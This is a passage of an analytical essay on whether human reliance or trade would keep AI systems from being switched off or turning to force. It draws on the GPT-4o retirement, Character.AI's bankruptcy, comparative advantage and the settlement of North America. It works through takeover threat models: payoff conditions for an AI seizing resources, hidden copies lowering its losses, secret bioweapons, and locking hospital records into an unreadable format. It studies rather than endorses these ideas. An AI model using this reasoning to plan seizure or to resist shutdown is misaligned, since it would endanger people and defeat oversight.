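A small group nevertheless changed the policy of a very large company. Joining together is one of Emerson's four remedies, and it helped here because OpenAI also depended on its customers. Some commenters said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Lai cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when unhappy customers leave, and voice, when they stay and complain. Earlier research on online platforms found that collective protest is more likely when leaving is difficult. Altman admitted that the sudden removal had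 been a mistake. He wrote that attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI ended the reprieve by announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. The company had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

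In terms of the switch-off rule, OpenAI had reduced its users' dependence by releasing a warmer successor, which narrowed the gap between V and V′, and by giving them six more months, which lowered S. Meanwhile, the expected harm had increased, at least for OpenAI. By February it faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). This machine-written incident database entry attributes the retirement to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

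The rule fits these events well, but it would have been hard to disprove because nobody outside OpenAI could measure any of its terms. Even the 0.1% is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so most people in the total could not have chosen it. And 0.1% of 700 million is still 700,000 people, far more than had posted under the hashtag, and their wishes only delayed the shutdown.

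*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English posts about the change, had argued that users' attachment makes a model harder to discontinue, so companies may keep old models longer than technical reasons justify. It also warned that this could leave people using models with known safety faults.

GPT-4o has lasted longer as a service for developers, who build models into their own software and whose programs may stop working when one is withdrawn. OpenAI will end that service on January 14, 2027, seventeen months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. It says some developers may be able to keep a retired model longer by paying for dedicated capacity. The difficulty of switching models seems to have kept GPT-4o available to developers for nearly a year longer than its admirers' campaign kept it in ChatGPT.

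OpenAI made all of these decisions. ChatGPT stayed in service throughout, and later models kept some of GPT-4o's manner, which OpenAI had tried to reproduce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own imitations before the February deadline. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which had been part of its response to the protest, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

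### Character.AI and the sale of its users' attachment

Character.AI lets people invent characters and talk to them, often for companionship or romance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it once handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume. If heavy use were enough to protect a service from being switched off, Character.AI should have been safe.

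Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its income from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court documents summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits over harm to users had added to its costs, but the company said the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

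To save money, Character.AI had already stopped developing its own large models and begun adapting open-weight ones. It had also withdrawn several popular models and replaced them with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of complaints and several online forums devoted to resisting the changes or finding alternatives. These users were as upset as GPT-4o's users, but Character.AI was losing money on them, so it had less reason to reverse the changes.

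After the filing, the board planned to sell the platform under court supervision. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the service down if it received no suitable bid. Whether users kept the service therefore depended on whether a buyer valued them enough to make one.

On December 2, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will get the brand, the apps and the AI models, and it intends to keep the service running. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. A judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

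Reliance does seem to have helped here, because the users were a large part of what made the service worth buying, although they did not defend it as the thought experiment imagined. Someone with two years of conversations with one character is unlikely to start again elsewhere, so a new owner can expect many users to stay. The price of $32 million was modest for a company that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. It would cover about four months of losses at August's rate, and comes to roughly $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts that state officials say the company holds.

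Those officials, 42 state attorneys general, tried to block the sale because of what users had confided, and a judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was backing the bidder (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The attorneys general say that 2.1 million of the American accounts belong to minors. The terms of the sale exclude the accounts of under-18s, so users' attachment to the service will not preserve it for those whom officials consider most vulnerable.

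The board, the bidders and the judge have had the most influence. If the sale goes through, the product will continue after the company is gone, as ChatGPT continued after GPT-4o. The characters may also survive. To their users, a character is mostly a name, a personality and a shared history, and another model can take these over more or less well.

In both cases, attachment increased the expected harm as well as the dependence. The people who would miss a companion most may also be the people it can hurt most. A system that tried to protect itself by making people love it would therefore gain defenders, but it would also increase the risk that users' families would sue.

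### How reliance forms, and how people can undo it

People probably rely on AI mostly for convenience. ChatGPT had grown from 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion by October 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. User counts show how many people would notice a shutdown, but not how much any of them would lose. Someone who asks an assistant for recipes every day, for example, would lose little by switching to another.

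Convenience at work can be harder to give up. Some of the users Lai studied had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and had built routines around its answers. A better rival doesn't help a business much if switching interrupts a project, but advance notice and the ability to transfer records do help. OpenAI advises developers to send the same requests to the old and new models and compare the results before they switch, which helps lower S.

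Attachment forms differently, and one large experiment has measured it. Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and "emotional dependence", which they scored from 1 to 5 based on how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they think they need it.

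Most participants did not become very attached. After a week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, and average use stayed near five minutes a day throughout. People used the expressive voice for longer than text, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. But when the researchers adjusted for time spent, users of either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent than users of text. People can apparently spend more time with a chatbot without becoming more dependent on it.

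People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and spent less time with others. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), each participant received $100 for completing the study, so the trial is a poor test of whether they would have come back unpaid.

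The trial's results suggest that only a minority of users become strongly attached. The heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, more than five times the mean. This fits the history of GPT-4o, where a small share of users objected very strongly and most moved on.

Some companion apps do more to keep people than ChatGPT did in the trial. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The apps answered about two in five with a guilt appeal, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app for good. These tactics can therefore prolong a conversation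 but drive away users who might otherwise have opposed switching the app off.

A cheaper or more capable assistant is unlikely to end a user's attachment, since the user wants that particular companion. Lai describes earlier research by Banks on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as inseparable from the app grieved as they would for a death. Advance warning, time to say goodbye, and any way to move the character to another service probably help.

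The third kind of reliance comes from lost skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. If the AI caused the whole decline, the doctors missed adenomas they would once have found in about one patient in seventeen. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workloads may also have differed between the two periods.

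Lost skill lowers V′, the value of doing without the AI, in the switch-off rule. If doctors get worse at working unaided, the hospital depends more on the AI even if the AI hasn't improved. This happens slowly, whether or not anyone likes the system or even thinks about it. The remedy is also slow. A hospital can sign a contract with a new supplier in a month, but it can restore its doctors' skill only through practice, for example by scheduling some examinations without AI every week.

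The three kinds of reliance also protect different things. Convenience does little to protect a system that has a close rival. Attachment can protect one model or character, although usually only for a few people. Lost skill mostly protects AI in general, because doctors who need help finding adenomas will accept it from any system that finds them. An AI system that tried to make itself indispensable by letting people lose their skills would therefore help its competitors too.

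### Companies as the ones who benefit

A sceptic could say that these cases concern companies rather than AI systems. OpenAI gave GPT-4o its manner, Character.AI designed its app, and the companies could make money from the resulting reliance or use it up. The models received nothing, and both companies discarded models when it suited them.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, a commentary by dfewer published by the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, develops one part of this objection, arguing that a company funded by advertising will keep its service just good enough to stop users from leaving in large numbers. Users' reliance gives the company room to treat them worse, and the switch-off rule can be used to calculate how much worse. In the worked example, the company could add advertisements or weaken the answers until each user was $56 a year worse off before they would be better off with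 the rival. Without a rival, the limit would be $320.

dfewer offers this as a prediction, and OpenAI says it puts users' trust before revenue and doesn't try to maximize the time they spend in ChatGPT. The commentary points out that these are descriptions of its present approach, which it could change. Character.AI did add advertisements and usage limits while its users protested, although a company so short of money may have had little choice.

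The objection is right about who has benefited so far. It doesn't refute premise 4, which is only that people lose something when a system is shut down, but it does change what follows from that premise. If the system in the thought experiment is a company's product, reliance protects the product for as long as the company or a buyer can profit from it, but protects the model inside only while replacing that model would cost more than keeping it. Companies have a strong incentive to make replacement cheap.

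A model with plans of its own would need people to rely on it in particular. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern in itself. The case of GPT-4o shows that users can oppose a model's retirement without any sign that the model intended it, and that their opposition may achieve little. A model could try something stronger than emotional attachment, such as keeping a hospital's records in a form that no other system could read. But that would also raise the hospital's costs, and a careful hospital would treat it as a fault and ask for its records back.

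A system is harder to switch off when nobody controls all the copies. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it held the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can stop supporting it, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. If a thousand firms had built such a model into their software, ending its use would require each of them to decide to stop using it, despite the expense and work of switching.

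## When trading with people would suit an AI better than force

The conclusion of the argument from usefulness, that a system does better by serving people than by fighting them, doesn't follow from its four premises. A popular and profitable assistant might still gain more by seizing the data centre it runs in than by paying the rent. People who expect trade to be the better option often appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. The law correctly shows that both sides can gain from trading compared with not trading, but it doesn't show that either side gains more from trade than from taking what the other has by force.

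### Hamburgers and cat videos

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than the other side would, even if the producer is worse at making everything. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

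The AI is better at making both hamburgers and videos, but its advantage is smaller in videos. To make one video, the person gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos. Suppose the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video. Both would be better off trading a video for any amount between one and four hamburgers.

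Armstrong then points out that the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person spent on one. The AI would rather trade than not trade, but it would much rather take the energy, because that would gain it 10,000 joules and the trade saved it only 10.

The law of comparative advantage compares trade with no interaction, where each side keeps its own resources and uses them alone. If the two sides differ in what they must give up to make each good, and trading itself uses few resources, then some exchange will leave both better off than if they had not interacted. The law assumes that each side will keep its resources, so it can't show that a stronger side would let a weaker one keep them.

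The theorem also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes, or whether either side's share is enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone earns by doing it.

### Comparing trade with seizure

Whether an AI should prefer trade depends partly on how likely a seizure is to fail. If a fight would end the trade whoever won, trade suits the AI better when

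T > pG − (1 − p)L − C

where T is what it would gain by continuing to trade, G is what it would gain from a successful seizure, p is the chance of success, L is what it would lose if it failed, and C is the cost of fighting, win or lose.

Armstrong imagines that the person can make a hundred videos a day and that the world will last for only one day. He thinks the AI would then try to take the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That energy would make 50,000 videos, so at those odds the AI could expect to gain one video, but it would give up the trade, which was saving it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. It should therefore want at least a one in 1,000 chance, even if it would lose nothing else by failing. If it would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it would need slightly better than even odds. If it would lose 99 times as much, it would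 need to be about 99% sure of winning.

Armstrong adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if the world lasted longer, because the energy would be worth more. But with a longer future ahead of it, the AI would also lose more if its attack failed and people deleted it. Armstrong does acknowledge that an AI would leave people alone if it expected to lose more by attacking them.

The person in the example could also make a better trade than the one Armstrong describes, by selling the AI the energy itself. The AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with 10,000 joules, so it could make 1,000 for the person and keep the other 5,000 joules. The person would have 1,000 hamburgers instead of two, and the AI would have half of what it could get by theft. Even if fighting used no resources and failure carried no penalty, the AI would need a better than even chance of success to make an attack worthwhile.

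If the AI gave only ten hamburgers for the energy, providing them would take 50 joules, so stealing the energy would gain it only 50 joules more than trading for it. An AI has little reason to rob people who accept so little in return. Peace could therefore last a long time on terms that were very bad for people, and those terms would depend on bargaining power.

### Horses, sunlight and an Oreo

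In this better trade, the person now makes a living from owning energy rather than from working. Nobody would give the person more than 20 joules for a video, because the AI can make one with that much. The person still needs 10,000 joules to make one, so someone who had to buy that energy first couldn't earn enough to eat.

Working horses had the same problem. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them. Clark observed that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed. Owners reduced the number of horses by breeding fewer, without having to fight them.

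Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AI might not wait for this to happen. Anyone who expects it to keep people for trade assumes that it would be unable or unwilling to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. People already clear forests to make room for more people. In Armstrong's example, the better partner could be a copy of the AI that runs on the person's energy and makes 500 videos for each one the person used to make.

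*AGI will not make labor worthless* disputes the comparison with horses. It argues that people can specialize in what they do relatively well, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI, and that they will own the wealth automation creates. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI training company Mechanize, expects most people to live on dividends, interest, welfare, gifts from relatives and the sale of assets. A few might work in jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

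Unlike horses, people own property, but property can also attract thieves. According to *AGI and war*, once AI makes human labour cheap, people will get all their income from property, which is easier to steal than labour. A country that invades its neighbour today damages much of what it wanted, because most of the neighbour's wealth is in its infrastructure and its people. If AI did the work, the invader could take the land and minerals and run copies of its own AI there.

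Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the same danger on a larger scale in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues against the belief that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of luxury goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send a stranger that much merely because he can afford it.

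Yudkowsky compares people's hope of buying their sunlight to hoping to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would have to want the cookie, value it at more than $77 and have no cheaper way of getting one. He would have to depend on the seller, and a superintelligence would not depend on people if it could make a substitute for whatever they sold.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could nearly always make a substitute for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book about superintelligence, they point out that a chess program plays worse with a human partner than alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI does by itself. They add that even if a superintelligence valued a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differ more from one another than people do and use less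 energy. But chess and diagnosis consist almost entirely of thinking, so they are weaker evidence about physical jobs such as replacing an electrical transformer.

One reader objected to Yudkowsky's choice of billionaire, replying that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who guessed that he would spare something for strangers would have been right. An AI might likewise spare people because it cared about them a little, but that would be a form of alignment and would not depend on trade. Another reader made the more damaging criticism that Yudkowsky had shown only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee trade, not that a superintelligence would lose more by trading than by going to war.

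### Ants and mosquitoes

Pessimists often say that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, agrees but thinks the usual explanation is wrong. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops and checking walls for leaks. People can't get this work by force. Killing the ants would get them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

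Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and might want $5 to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is more than the crumbs that Grace thinks fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The ants would probably be cheaper even on a flat floor, which people can clean easily, and much cheaper on the outside of a skyscraper.

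According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want, and ants may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. Some trades would need only a very simple message. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not stop them from trading with us.

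Critics doubt that a shared language would be enough for trade. An ant that could talk might still be too stupid to follow our instructions, and people might be too stupid to follow a superintelligence's. Grace replies that two parties can make a deal without sharing all their concepts. The critics' stronger objection is that an AI might eventually build something that does everything people do, whereas people can't build reliable ant-sized robots. Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, but expects them to keep some niche uses for a while.

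Barnett makes a similar argument about mosquitoes. People could offer them large amounts of stored blood in return for never biting anyone again. The mosquitoes would have a steady supply of food, and people would avoid the bites and many tropical diseases. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes can't understand or keep an agreement, not because people are more powerful.

A critic replied that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if they could trade with mosquitoes. Barnett answered that extermination would be very difficult and would harm the environment, whereas most mosquito species would accept blood from cattle or pigs. A rational agent chooses the cheapest way to get what it wants. Technology might make extermination cheaper, but it might also make stored blood cheaper, and Barnett thought anyone who expected extermination to end up cheaper should explain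 why its cost would fall faster.

The critic's best answer was that extermination is a one-time expense. Suppose feeding the mosquitoes cost $1 billion a year. At 5% interest, funding this forever would take $20 billion, so any safe method of extermination that cost less than that would be the better choice. Similarly, an AI that got rid of people would spend resources on the fight only once and could then use their land and energy indefinitely, without having to keep the air breathable or leave room for farms.

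Mosquitoes can also bite, so people would trade with them mainly to stop the harm they do, while people who traded with an AI would presumably have to offer it something useful. Barnett said the example was meant only to refute the idea that the strong never trade with the weak. It does refute that, but it doesn't show how long the strong would keep trading once they had an alternative that took fewer resources.

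### The price of a fight

Barnett argues that taking over the world would be risky for an AI, because the plan could fail or people could discover it early, and every ally the AI recruits makes discovery more likely. An AI that is very good at its work could instead earn a high income and buy what it wants. Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at about 5%, assuming AI transforms the world economy this century.

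Theories of war give his optimism some support. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* describes a view common among social scientists, that rational parties who are well informed and can negotiate usually do worse by fighting than by trading, even if their goals are completely different.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader used Costa Rica to explain why an easy victory may not be worth having. The United States could occupy the country without much trouble, but it would presumably gain less than the small amount it would spend. Similarly, the atoms in human bodies are hardly worth a fight, since an AI could get similar atoms from rocks. An AI that conquered people might also give other AI systems reason to fear that they were next.

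Yudkowsky's defenders replied that there might be no fight, because a superintelligence might secretly design a virus that spread around the world before anyone had symptoms. C would then be close to zero. They also thought the AI would gain much more than a few atoms. With more energy early on, it could send out more probes and reach star systems that would otherwise drift out of range as the universe expands. The reader who had mentioned Costa Rica expected dangerous technologies to arrive gradually and spread, which would give people time to develop defences.

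Most of this disagreement is about p, C and G, and nobody has measured any of them for a superintelligence. Barnett's argument is much stronger if many AI systems are similarly powerful than if one is far ahead, because an attacker would then have to worry about rivals. His critics mostly have in mind a world where one system is far ahead.

War can also break out when both sides would have done better to avoid it. *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, by Goldstein, argues that two of the standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AI. The first is poor information. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work. If an AI thought it had a 99% chance of winning and people thought the AI had a 50% chance, each side might reject any settlement that the other would accept. The second is that one or both sides may be unable to make a promise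 that the other can trust.

### Furs and land in North America

Both sides of this debate cite the European settlement of North America. Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a stronger society that found something more profitable than trading peacefully and leaving the other side its land. When another pessimist wrote that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans, a reader called this "wildly mistaken". Colonists bought large amounts of fur, deerskin and land, and in Massachusetts they used wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal money.

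In a 1994 article, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied the change from trade to war between the United States and Native Americans. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, they found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the country's founding until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles became much more common while treaties stopped.

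Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the growth of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a good reason to negotiate. Afterwards, they could ask the federal government to send troops. The American Conservative adds that the army's officers had careers and budgets that depended on further fighting, and that the Plains nations moved with the bison herds, which made their land claims harder to enforce and purchases more complicated.

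Even the purchases involved force. Wood (1992) examined the treaties in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) maps 222 cessions between 1804 and 1970, covering 576 million acres. They include a tract the size of North Carolina that the Quapaw sold in 1818 and a small parcel that the government seized from the Santee Sioux in 1958 to build a dam. The government paid about $2.6 billion for the land, or more than $8.5 billion after adjusting for inflation, which is about $15 an acre. The history site Bunk describes this as far less than the land was worth.

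Europeans and Native Americans therefore traded extensively for a long time. Native Americans still lost 98% of their land in what is now the continental United States, according to *Louisiana Purchases*, a study of the federal office that managed many of the cessions. The optimists are right that a stronger side may trade for generations, but trade didn't protect Native Americans once the people who wanted their land could fight for it with little loss.

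What the stronger side wanted also mattered. Traders needed people who knew how to trap beavers and prepare skins, so driving those people away would have left the traders with no furs to buy. Settlers wanted land, which was there whether its owners stayed or not. Grace's ants are like the trappers because they have to be alive and willing to work, while Yudkowsky's sunlight is like the land because it would be there even if people were gone.

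### Thompson's patient thief

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses a simple model to ask when a powerful AI indifferent to human welfare would take everything people have. In the model, the AI wants zinc, which people own. If a government can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival AI's territory, it steals only a little so that they stay.

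If people can't flee either, the AI may tax them. Suppose it can take 100 tonnes of zinc this year, but will then get only 5 tonnes a year because people who have lost everything make very little. Or it can tax them 30 tonnes a year indefinitely. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc at about 74% or more of this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

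In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then make just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

These results depend on the AI needing people to make the zinc. If it could seize the mines and produce 200 tonnes a year with its own machines, it would do better to seize them, and a more patient AI would gain more. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at making zinc might leave the work to them, since it could spend its time designing tiny machines instead. This is comparative advantage again, and it is persuasive only while the AI's time is scarce. If the AI could easily copy itself, one copy could run the mine while another designed the machines.

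Thompson's conclusion is also more modest than it sounds. In the cases where the AI skims or taxes, it never trades with people, because taking some of their zinc is always better for it than paying for it. It might even enslave them, though Thompson expects it to feed and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. People survive in all of these cases, but in some of them the AI treats them worse than a trading partner would.

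### Facts that would change the balance

The value of continued trade, T, is the easiest term to observe. It depends on how much more an AI would have to spend to get the same work from a machine, so the cost of robots compared with human wages is a useful guide. It also depends on how long the AI expects to keep running, since companies replace their models quickly. A model with plans of its own that expected to be retired next month would gain almost nothing from further trade, even if people valued its work highly. It would also have less to lose by fighting, unless it cared about its successors.

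The possible loss, L, would be smaller for an AI that had hidden copies of itself elsewhere, because deleting one copy would no longer end its plans. L would be larger if other AI systems refused to deal with a system that had attacked people. The cost of fighting, C, depends on who bears it. American settlers became more willing to fight when the army fought for them, and an AI might likewise be more willing if it could get one country to attack another on its behalf.

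People can lower p, the chance that an AI's use of force succeeds, by monitoring AI systems closely and by defending the things an attacker would need, such as laboratories that make viruses. Better tests of AI systems' abilities would also make either side less likely to misjudge p. An AI that overestimated p could start a war that it would lose but that would still kill people.

The gain from seizure, G, depends on what the AI could do with what it took. Suppose the free assistant described earlier makes a profit of $100 million a year. At 5% interest, that income is worth $2 billion if it lasts forever. A data centre might be worth $10 billion, so if the assistant had nothing else to lose and fighting were free, it would do better to seize one whenever its chance of success was above 20%. But the data centre is worth $10 billion only to an owner who can get electricity, spare parts and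 new chips for it. If people stopped supplying them, the assistant couldn't keep the machines running.

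## What AI systems still need from people

If people stopped helping an AI that had seized a data centre, some effects would come much sooner than others. Without electricity, the machines would stop once the backup supply ran out. Without repairs, the AI would lose servers over months. Without new chips, it could run for years, but it couldn't grow. A mine closure might not affect the AI until manufacturers had used up their stocks.

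Machines do part of the work in all of these industries, but none of them runs without people. Output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if people stopped working, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR.

### Electricity and data centres

New power stations and data centres take a lot of skilled labour. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, uses an estimate of about 5 person-years per megawatt of data centre capacity and 6 per megawatt of generation. A one-gigawatt data centre with its own power station would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, or 2,750 people working for four years. An AI population that stayed the same size would avoid most of this work, but somebody would still have to maintain the turbines and repair power lines after storms.

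Meta is testing robots that swap cables and restart servers in data centres, according to *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026). One worker fears that robots could replace up to 80% of the human work, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Even if that happened, people would still do at least a fifth of that work.

### Chips and the machines that make them

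Chip factories are highly automated, but they still employ thousands of people. At the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, about 700 sealed pods travel on overhead tracks, carrying silicon wafers between machines. The site also has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026).

Some of TSMC's staff look after its automation. The company has advertised for technicians to maintain its wafer transport system in twelve-hour day and night shifts. The work involves climbing, lifting heavy objects and working in confined spaces. TSMC has also advertised for engineers to find and fix faults in its chipmaking machines.

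Samsung wants robots to take over this kind of work. Machines already move the wafers in its factories, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings (이, 2026, *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*). Samsung plans to choose partner companies this year, evaluate their technology in 2027 and bring in robots from 2028. It is expected to start with routine equipment maintenance (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly working on a common way to charge factory robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

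Robots have made more progress with inspection. Two four-legged robots at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant have carried out more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a success rate of 99%, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). Early next year the company will begin testing a humanoid robot, partly to find out which jobs it can do. Inspection is the easier part of maintenance, and people still have to fix the problems the robots find.

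Chipmakers depend on other specialists too. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and these contain parts that only two German companies, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, can make, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, an online guide to the supply chain. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production.

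### Mines and transport

AI's supply chain begins at mines all over the world. Globaia has mapped about 400 of the sites that AI relies on, including Spruce Pine in North Carolina, a source of very pure quartz, and Kolwezi, a mining city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Machines do much of the digging and hauling, but people operate, load or repair most of them. A self-driving truck can replace a driver, but someone may still have to unload it.

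Cotra would like a detailed map of how much of this chain, from power stations to chip factories, is already automated. It would show how many people could stop work today without affecting the AI systems, and whether that number is growing.

### Money and permission

An AI also needs money and legal permission. It can handle some payments itself, as the Automaton does with its cryptocurrency wallet, but somebody has to be willing to accept them. A person or firm still has to own the company and sign the lease.

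Servers need electricity whether or not people exist, but AI systems need money and permission only because people own the power stations and can call the police. Robots can't give permission in people's place, but AI systems would no longer need permission or money if they could run every power station, mine and factory on their own and nobody was left to stop them.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for forecasters. Her definition covers the AI systems, their chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. Together they must be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

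To grow, such a population might at first fit more copies on its existing machines by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine more quartz, make more chips and build more power stations. Over longer periods it would also have to find new materials when old ones ran out and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Whether an AI system is self-sufficient depends on both its abilities and the work people let it do. Suppose a model could run a power station by controlling robots, but the power company owned no robots and employed people to do the work. If everyone died, the model would have to get robots built and working before the grid failed. Cotra grants that it might find a creative solution, but being able to run the station would not be enough to make it self-sufficient.

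Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly. Someone who expects power companies and mines to change more slowly could share her view of AI's abilities and still expect AI to need people for much longer.

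### Ten years or fifty

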